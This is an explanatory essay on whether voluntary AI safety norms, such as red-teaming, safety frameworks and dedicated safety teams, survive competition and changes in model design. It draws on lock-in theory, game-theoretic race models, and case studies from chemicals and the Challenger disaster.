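# Do early AI safety norms last? How competition and new kinds of models have tested them

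## What an AI safety norm is and how to tell whether it has lasted

AI safety norms are practices that companies building advanced AI expect of themselves and one another to prevent serious harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Companies adopted most of these practices voluntarily between 2017 and 2024, when few laws covered the technology. Competition has since become much stronger, which gives companies a reason to skip safety practices that take time, such as testing. Companies have also changed how they build their models, and a test designed for one kind of model may reveal little about the next.

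The number of norms that have survived depends partly on what counts as survival. A company can keep a rule in its published policy but stop following it, or delete the rule but continue to follow it.

### Basic terms

A safety norm can exist without anyone writing it down. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had outside experts "red-team" the model, meaning they attacked it to find out what harm it could do. No law required this. A few months later, AI companies put the practice in writing as the first item in a set of promises to the White House.

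Those promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies complied.

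A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers tend to define the category by computing power. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, says the law covers developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of it. Small differences in wording determine which companies have obligations. The White House text of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company trailing the leaders could release its next model without any obligations under the text. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

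A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, has a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and more than half of those announcements came that year.

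A system card is the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4. A system card describes one model at one point in time, whereas a framework applies until the company revises it.

### What a lasting norm is worth

People who work on AI safety early, while few others do, can hope for two kinds of benefit. One is a head start, where developers adopt a good practice sooner than they otherwise would. The other is a lasting default, where the practice becomes normal in the industry and keeps standards higher long after everyone else has caught up. The second benefit depends entirely on the practice lasting.

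Suppose a practice is worth 1 unit of safety a year, and developers adopt it 3 years earlier than they otherwise would. Suppose the early start also leads to higher standards, worth an extra 0.2 units a year from year 3 to year 20. If nothing lapses, the head start yields 3 × 1 = 3 units and the higher standards yield 17 × 0.2 = 3.4 units, for a total of 6.4, more than half of which comes after the head start ends.

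Now let both the practice and the higher standard lapse at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, counted from the day of adoption. The share still in force after *t* years is then e^(−0.5*t*), which comes to 61% after one year, 37% after two and 22% after three. Adding up the surviving share over the first three years gives (1 − e^(−1.5)) / 0.5, or about 1.55 units. By year 3 so little remains that the next 17 years contribute only 0.09. The total is about 1.6 units, a quarter of the original figure. A slower lapse falls in between:

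| Lapse rate per year | Gain in years 0–3 | Gain in years 3–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 6.40 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.09 | 1.64 |

The total depends more on how fast the higher standard lapses than on when the lapse begins. If the standard began to lapse only in year 3, the total at the fast rate would rise to about 1.95, still less than a third of 6.4. Starting from the fast rate, a fourth year of head start adds about 0.14 units, while halving the lapse rate to 0.25 adds about 0.84. On these numbers, someone with limited effort would do more by making the practice last than by starting it sooner.

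Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Real norms rarely fade at a steady rate, because they can change suddenly when a company rewrites a policy or closes a team. The example also assumes that the practice is worth as much in year 19 as in year 1. If developers move to a kind of model that an old test does not suit, the test may be worth little by then, and it may even do harm by taking up time that people could spend designing a better one. The longer a practice lasts, the more its benefits or harms add up.

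### Three measures of survival

Judging whether a norm has lasted means looking at the text of the rule, what the company does, and the staff and computing power behind the rule. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) that stability depends on how people carry out the rules as well as on the rules staying the same. They also argue that people can exploit the letter of a rule while violating its spirit, which is a reason to look beyond the text.

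Text is the easiest of the three to check, since anyone can compare two versions of a policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven of them. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The earlier versions held roughly 540 commitments, so those 230 were a little over four in ten of the total, and about as many stayed intact. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. The coding deserves some caution because Zhu was the only person who worked on it. Claude models did the repeat checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

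The companies' own summaries of their revisions are a poor guide to what changed. On Zhu's strict count, the summaries did not identify 64% of the material changes, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The figure falls to 30% on a lenient count, which gives credit for mentioning the general class of commitment that changed. When Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI research, it replaced "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording contains no number, but the company's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with altered versions without a new version label, although only two of those replacements made material changes.

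A text can also last because it requires so little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development, so a company can keep the clause in force without ever taking the step.

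What companies do in practice is harder to observe. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical files someone would take to steal a model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

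A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence in the company's own publications, and companies have decent reasons to keep quiet about security. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of neglect, though good evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether there was any. The scores also cover only practice at the end of 2024, so researchers would have to repeat the scoring to find out whether it was growing or shrinking.

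A company can keep its safety promises only while it has enough people and computing power to do so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to assign "sufficient resources" to their internal safety governance, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The phrase doesn't specify how many staff or how much computing power, so nobody can check whether a company has complied. The companies' frameworks are little more specific. When Stelling and colleagues checked them for a dedicated executive in charge of risk, the median score was 0%.

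Changes in resources can still come to light when a company reorganises. In mid-2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which it had set up to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that this triggered no accountability mechanism, because no outside body had the standing to demand an explanation. Closing a team doesn't prove that the work stopped, since its members may continue it elsewhere in the company, but the company no longer has the team whose job was to insist on it.

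OpenAI's record in 2024 shows how far the measures can diverge. The text of its White House commitments did not change, and its practice, judged on evidence through the end of that year, earned the highest score of any signatory. But it also closed its best-known safety team that year. Someone looking only at the text or the score would have concluded that OpenAI's safety norms were holding. Conversely, a company may soften a clause to limit its legal exposure and still run the same tests.

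Practice matters more than text or resources, because a rule prevents harm only when someone acts on it. Text and resources are worth tracking mainly as evidence of practice that outsiders cannot see directly. Losing the staff who carry out a norm weakens it more than losing a sentence from its written text.

### Four kinds of change

Norms seldom disappear suddenly, and political scientists have terms for the slower ways in which rules change. In their *Introduction* to a 2005 book on advanced economies, Streeck and Thelen objected that scholars tended to dismiss gradual changes as minor adjustments. Mahoney and Thelen drew on that work's categories to define four kinds of gradual change.

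- Displacement removes a rule and puts another in its place. In China and Cuba, markets competed with state-controlled arrangements and began to take over from them.
- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones. A government that offers school vouchers leaves neighbourhood schools in place but may slowly draw away their pupils and money.
- Drift leaves the text of a rule alone while changed circumstances weaken its effect. Japan's ruling party neglected to move parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there, so the same electoral map produced more and more lopsided results.
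- Conversion keeps the name of a rule or body and turns it to another purpose. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission and became a general community organisation.

The 2005 work included a fifth kind, exhaustion, which Mahoney and Thelen left out. In exhaustion, an institution brings about its own collapse. The blog post *Characterising institutional change* (2011) gives Marx's account of capitalism as the leading example.

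Comparing texts reveals displacement and layering. Changing "must" to "may" in a clause is a small case of displacement, because a weaker rule replaces the old one. Drift and conversion leave the wording intact, so a study like Zhu's would record the commitment as retained. A rule that requires tests only above a fixed amount of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) would drift if developers learned to get the same abilities with less compute. A safety team would undergo conversion if it kept its name but switched to handling customer complaints.

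Mahoney and Thelen also predict which kind of change to expect, based on whether anyone can block a change to the rule and how much discretion people have in interpreting it. If blocking is easy, they expect layering when discretion is low and drift when it is high. If nobody can block a change, they expect displacement when discretion is low and conversion when it is high. Nobody outside a company can block changes to its voluntary commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks are loosely worded, which leaves more discretion. The theory therefore suggests conversion for the vague clauses and displacement, through open rewriting, for the precise ones. Zhu counted many weakened clauses, which fits the prediction of open rewriting. Conversion is harder to confirm because the evidence for it is inside the companies.

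### The norms and their dates

At first, most of these norms depended on little more than a company's willingness to follow them. Law and pressure from buyers, investors and employees might also hold a company to them. Each date marks an event that gave the norm a clear public form.

- June 2017: training models on human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.
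- June 2018: refusing military work. Google ruled out building AI for weapons after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.
- February 2019: holding back a finished model. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version.
- July 2023: dedicated safety teams. OpenAI set up its superalignment team and promised it a share of the company's computing power.
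- September 2023: the promise to pause. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, with a commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.
- October 2023: compute thresholds. A US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.
- May 2024: published safety frameworks. Companies promised them in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). California made them compulsory for large developers through SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records.
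- September 2024: keeping a model's written reasoning readable. OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and argued for leaving that reasoning unpolished so that people could monitor it.

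## Why an early safety practice might become permanent

A company will usually keep a safety practice if dropping it would cause more trouble than continuing it. This is called lock-in, and it could make an early safety practice a lasting default even if the practice is no longer useful or a better one exists.

Economists used the theory in the 1980s to explain why whole industries stay with one technology, and political scientists later extended it to laws and institutions. Its best-known example is the typewriter keyboard.

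### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY keyboard layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built an early typewriter in the 1860s. The metal bars that printed the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes changed the keys from alphabetical order to make jams less common. The arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873, but it sold badly, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s.

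Rival manufacturers soon built typewriters with no typebars to jam. Some used a layout called Ideal, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row. Those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. The engineering reason for QWERTY was disappearing, yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines started offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Employers wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Each purchase and each course of lessons therefore gave the next buyer or learner a reason to choose QWERTY. Manufacturers could also switch layouts at little cost, but trained typists would have had to retrain, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

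David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout patented in 1932. According to those experiments, typists who retrained on it worked fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

### Four sources of increasing returns

A practice has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people use it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) lists four conditions that produce increasing returns, drawn from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI safety.

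Set-up costs are the simplest reason an early safety practice might become permanent, because people tend to keep practices that are expensive to start but cheap to continue. A company that tests models for dangerous abilities must first write software to run the tests and pay experts to design the questions. Testing the next model then costs much less, if it is similar enough for the same software and questions to work.

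Staff who have tested several models also get better at telling whether a model lacks an ability or merely failed to show it. Developers may likewise have got better at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer, because they have practised it for years. But people can take this knowledge with them when they leave. David noticed the same problem with typists, whose employers had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another firm.

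A practice that helps people coordinate is more valuable to each user when others use it too. The EH.net encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. If every frontier developer ran the same test for help with biological weapons, governments could compare the results and outside testers could work for several companies without starting afresh. But much of that benefit would go to the governments and testers, and a company with a poor result might prefer a test whose results nobody could compare. Shared language may be more likely to last. David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) compares organisations' codes and information channels to long-lasting equipment. Terms like "capability threshold" could persist in the same way because staff, regulators and outside researchers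 all use them.

The last source is expectations. If people think an unpopular option will leave them at a disadvantage, they choose what they expect others to choose, which helps make the expectation come true. A company that expects governments to require safety frameworks has a reason to write one early. Expectations can also undo a practice. If each company expects its rivals to drop a test, each has a reason to prepare to drop it too.

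### How Arthur's model works

Arthur contributed a mathematical model in which small early events decide which technology wins. He set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which went through 14 rewrites over six years, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it. The journal version was *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

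In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose technology A or technology B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person's payoff is their own preference plus a gain for every earlier adopter of the same technology. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are

- from A: *a* + *r* × (earlier adopters of A)
- from B: *b* + *r* × (earlier adopters of B)

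where *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is the gain per earlier adopter. This person switches to B when B's lead in adopters exceeds (*a* − *b*) / *r*, the strength of the preference divided by the gain per adopter. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the 1989 version, derives the same threshold.

Suppose A and B are two methods of testing AI models. Some firms prefer A by 4 units of value and others prefer B by 4, and each earlier adopter of a method adds 1 unit to its value through shared know-how. As long as neither method leads by more than 4 adopters, every firm follows its own preference, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. Once either method leads by 5, every later firm chooses it and the lead can only grow. If B leads by 10, a firm that prefers A gains 10 units of know-how by choosing B and gives up the 4 units by which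 it prefers A, so it is 6 units better off with B.

If the two methods start tied, each has a 50% chance of winning, and an average of 25 firms must choose before one wins. Starting with a lead of 2 raises A's chance to 70%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 80%. Early advocates of a safety practice can hope to improve its odds in the same way.

Late intervention is much more expensive. Persuading a firm that prefers A to choose it takes a subsidy of more than 6 units when B leads by 10, and more than 16 when B leads by 20. Arthur warned that small subsidies to the losing technology would achieve nothing, while large ones could drive out the winner.

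Lock-in in this model requires many adopters, but there are few frontier developers. If 12 firms, roughly the number with safety frameworks, choose once each, the chance that either method reaches a lead of five firms is 29%. Lock-in becomes more likely if each new AI model counts as a fresh choice, but companies then also have more chances to switch methods.

Lock-in also depends on the gains continuing to grow. Arthur found that if they level off, both technologies can survive. In the example, if shared know-how could never be worth more than 3 units, no firm would give up a preference worth 4. The know-how must also pass between firms. Arthur assumed the technologies were open to everyone and excluded trade secrets. A company that keeps its testing methods private may improve with practice, but it gives other companies no reason to adopt them.

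### What happens when the technology changes

A paradigm shift, meaning a change in architecture or training that alters which safety methods work, can reduce the value of what companies have learned. Suppose B leads by 10 units and developers then move to a new architecture on which only 30% of the know-how is useful. B's lead is then worth 3 units, less than the 4 units by which some firms prefer A, so those firms choose A again.

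B would still be the favourite, with an 80% chance of winning again if each new adopter adds a full unit of know-how about the new architecture. A larger lead would have kept the choice from reopening, since a lead of 14 would still be 4.2 units after the change. On these assumptions, new architectures mainly threaten practices that are recent or whose know-how is specific to one kind of model.

Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, then adjust their equipment and habits to it. When conditions change, they are reluctant to give up that investment. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and Britain's railways, whose small wagons had suited early traffic but not the heavier traffic that came later.

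The two cases differ in how much of the old investment remains usable. British wagons still fitted British tracks after the wagons had become too small. A safety test could survive in the same way if its software runs on new models, even if the results no longer show much about those models. If the software stops working, companies have to pay the set-up costs again, and some may decide not to. Survival in this account depends on whether the test still runs, so a paradigm shift could preserve a poor test and end a good one.

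### The dispute over inefficient lock-in

The economists Margolis and Liebowitz have disputed the QWERTY story since 1990. They accept that early choices influence later ones, which economists call path dependence, but deny that markets often remain stuck with bad choices. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995) separates three claims that they think other writers had confused. Monotonous Menagerie's blog post *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (2011) summarises the first two.

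- First-degree path dependence: early events affect the outcome, but nobody is worse off. An example would be a country that drives on the left when driving on the right would have been just as good.
- Second-degree path dependence: people choose sensibly on the information they have, later regret the choice, and find it costly to change. They could not have done better at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence: people stay with an inferior option although they could have avoided or corrected the mistake. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw gives a strict version, in which people know of a better option, and switching would not cost much.

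Margolis and Liebowitz accept that the first two are common but argue that the third rests on implausible assumptions. If one option is better in the long run, somebody can usually make money by investing in it early. Patents, property rights and capital markets let investors collect the later profits, so they have a reason to bear the early losses.

In a 2009 experiment, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how likely people in a market are to stay with an inferior product and found no examples of it, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. This is some evidence that markets don't get stuck with inferior products, but a laboratory cannot easily reproduce the decades of training and equipment that Paul David thought had held QWERTY in place.

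Other research supports part of David's account. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic search experiments and found strong evidence that specific historical circumstances had shaped the layout. Yet Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, write that David's article left many readers with two important misconceptions. These positions can be reconciled, because historical accident could have produced a layout about as good as its rivals, which would be first-degree path dependence.

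Much of this dispute does not matter to someone who wants a good safety practice to last, because Margolis and Liebowitz accept that early choices can have lasting effects. Their objection matters more if the worry is that an outdated test will persist after a better one exists. Evidence from private markets suggests that this danger is smaller than David believed, but Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that less is known about lock-in outside markets.

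Pierson has two replies. The first is that a mistake no policymaker could have prevented can still have large consequences, so anyone trying to explain an outcome should study it. The second, which is more relevant to safety, is that the market corrects mistakes only when an investor can profit from the correction, and nobody can patent an institution. A better test for dangerous abilities mostly benefits the public, so investors have little reason to pay for replacing a bad one. The market is therefore a weaker remedy for bad safety tests than for bad keyboards.

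### Why increasing returns may not be enough

The same gap between private and public benefit creates a problem for the lock-in argument. The adopters in Arthur's model have to choose a technology because their old machinery is wearing out and they cannot work without a replacement. His model can therefore explain why companies choose one safety test over another, but not why they test at all.

Suppose a test costs a company 10 units a year, saves it 2 by preventing embarrassing failures, and protects the public from harm worth 30. The company loses 8 units a year by running the test. If shared software and experienced staff halve the cost, it still loses 3. It would keep the test out of self-interest only if the cost fell below 2. If the company gained nothing from the test, it would have no reason to continue even if the test were free. Pierson calls this problem free-riding, where people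 have little reason to help pay for something they will enjoy either way.

A company needs less outside pressure to keep a safety practice that costs less. Coordination and expectations may help more, since they can increase what the company gains by keeping the practice. Once customers and regulators expect a system card with every major model, a company that omits one may lose business or be investigated. A practice that improves the product is even easier to sustain, because the company profits from it directly.

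Adopters in Arthur's model also never change their choice, but AI companies can revise their policies at any time, and many of those in Zhu's comparison had already done so. Older companies may be weakening a practice even if every new company adopts it.

Pierson gives several reasons political arrangements last longer than commercial ones. Competition seldom eliminates a political institution. The results of a policy are hard to measure, so mistakes often go uncorrected. The people who write political rules also make them hard to change, partly to bind their successors. Amending the US Constitution, for instance, requires several supermajorities.

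Voluntary safety norms have only some of these protections. The companies that follow them compete intensely and can rewrite their own policies. Safety results are at least as hard to measure as political ones, so a company may keep a test that nobody can prove useless, or drop a useful one because nobody can show what it prevented. A practice that becomes law gains more of the protection Pierson describes, because legislators must agree to remove it.

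Pierson also offers evidence that organisations can last a long time. He cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades. The sample includes only associations that had already grown very large, so it provides little evidence about whether small groups survive. A safety team inside a company is small and depends on one employer for its money, and one such team, OpenAI's superalignment team, lasted about a year.

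Even where increasing returns are strong, Pierson expects a practice to change when new conditions disrupt whatever was keeping it in place. For a safety test, the disruption could be a new architecture on which the old software fails, or a rival that skips the test and gains customers by releasing its model sooner.

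## Why competition might wear it away

When a rival skips a safety test and releases its model sooner, a company has to choose between falling behind and skipping the test too. If every company skips it, the norm collapses, even though all of them might have preferred to keep it. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

Many experts regard competition as one of the main dangers in AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years, assuming no new safeguards. Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. These ratings are opinions about how bad the problem could be, and they don't show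 how competition would weaken a norm.

### The collective-action argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the argument while working at OpenAI. They start from the ordinary reasons companies make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. These reasons are weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Competition then weakens them further:

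1. Testing takes time and money that a company could spend on developing its next model faster.
2. Finishing first is worth more than finishing second, since the leader can win customers who find it costly to switch and can secure scarce data, hardware and researchers.
3. One company cuts its safety work to speed up, which improves its chance of finishing first and reduces everyone else's.
4. The others cut their own safety work to catch up.
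5. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

A price war is also a collective-action problem, but customers benefit from it. Here the public loses along with the companies.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have together raised the minimum standard. On this argument, competition should erode safety norms mainly where these pressures are weak.

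The second step is the most doubtful. Companies that enter the field late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues accept that this sometimes outweighs the benefit of being first, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Anthropic later used a version of the argument to explain changes to its promise to pause.

### A model of the race

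*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

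A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The parameter *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is 1, dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

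Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case has *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*.
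- It takes an extra risk *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*.

The two balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) exceeds 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same *e* and *μ*, the chance of disaster is 80%.

If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weak teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by the full size of that lead, *Δ*. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety level is down to *Δ*/*e*, so a leader with a small lead takes few precautions. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

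| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With the importance of capability at *μ* = 6 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

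Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates safety norms that involve publishing test results, because rivals may be able to work out from the results how close they are to the leader. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

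The model contains no data, and its percentages are not forecasts. It also assumes a single race with a finish line, but Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a race that never ends. If so, the companies compete again with each new AI model, and each can respond to what the others did last time.

### When rivals can sustain a norm

Consider two firms that each decide whether to keep a safety norm. The payoffs to one of them are:

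| | Rival keeps the norm | Rival breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the norm | 3 | 0 |
| Firm breaks the norm | 5 | 1 |

If the firms meet only once, each does better by breaking the norm whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other firm keeps the norm, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. So both break the norm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

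Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to part of this example. A firm is more likely to keep the norm if it trusts its rival to do the same, if the result when both keep it (3) is better, or if being the only one to keep it (0) does the firm less harm. It also helps if breaking the norm alone (5) brings a smaller gain, or if the result when both break it (1) is worse.

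Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile without changing the payoffs. Suppose each firm keeps the norm until the other breaks it, then breaks it forever. A firm that breaks the norm gains 2 in the first period (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). Whether that is worth it depends on the discount factor *δ*, the value of a payoff next period as a share of the same payoff now. The later losses are worth 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. The norm holds when *δ* is at least 0.5, because those losses are then at least as large as the gain.

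Secrecy makes the norm harder to sustain. If a breach stays hidden for three periods, the firm collects the extra 2 three times before its rival responds. The norm then holds only if *δ*³ is at least 0.5, which means a discount factor of at least about 0.79. If a firm thinks there is a 30% chance that the next model will end the race, its discount factor is at most 0.7. At 0.7, it would keep the norm if its rival could monitor it, but not if a breach would stay hidden for three periods. Openness about safety work therefore helps sustain the norm in this game, even though openness about capability can make Armstrong's race more dangerous.

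Permanent retaliation also has a serious weakness, because a firm may wrongly suspect its rival. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period, the norm has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten periods. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can prevent such a collapse. When the norm is a safety test, a firm retaliates by dropping its own test, which harms the public too.

A fine avoids these problems. If a firm is certain to pay 2 whenever it breaks the norm, breaking it alone leaves the firm with 3, the same as keeping it. If its rival breaks the norm, breaking it too leaves the firm with −1, less than the 0 it gets by keeping it. The fine works however little the firms care about the future, but it must be larger if a firm might not be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine would have to be 8.

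Companies may find it hard to impose such penalties on one another, because antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter AI companies from working together on safety, even where doing so would be legal. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what the law permits.

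### Erosion inside a company

In these games, firms break a norm deliberately. Companies can also abandon one without ever deciding to, through a series of small savings.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how this happens in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Work has to stay within three limits. The company fails if costs get too high, staff cannot cope if the workload gets too heavy, and accidents happen if safety gets too low. Managers push to cut costs and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move everyday work towards the safety limit, which is usually the hardest to see. Extra layers of protection can make that limit even harder to see, because one layer may stop working without any visible effect.

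This is often called drift too, but it is a change in how people work, while political scientists use the word for a change in people's circumstances.

If a developer shortened its testing by 10% with each release, no single cut would be dramatic, but after ten releases only 35% of the original testing time would be left. Even if the cuts doubled the risk of a serious failure from 1% to 2% per release, the chance of ten releases without one would fall only from 90% to 82%, so a clean record would be poor evidence that the cuts were safe.

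In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they came to treat it as an acceptable risk and accepted more of it on later flights. In January 1986 a seal failed and all seven crew members died. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's procedures, so stricter obedience to the rules would not have prevented the accident.

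Competition increases the pressure to save time, but this kind of erosion involves no clear breach that rivals could punish. A company could make the erosion easier to notice by setting a minimum in advance, such as a number of days of testing before each release.

### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

The US chemical industry tried to maintain a safety norm without penalties. Its reputation had suffered in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme had six codes containing over 100 management practices, but it set no specific targets for reducing pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

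*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for each facility's size and type of production. Firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that didn't. After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members.

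King and Lenox also compared firms' pollution relative to their sectors from 1990. Members again improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms. That control relies on firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", making poor performers look like everyone else.

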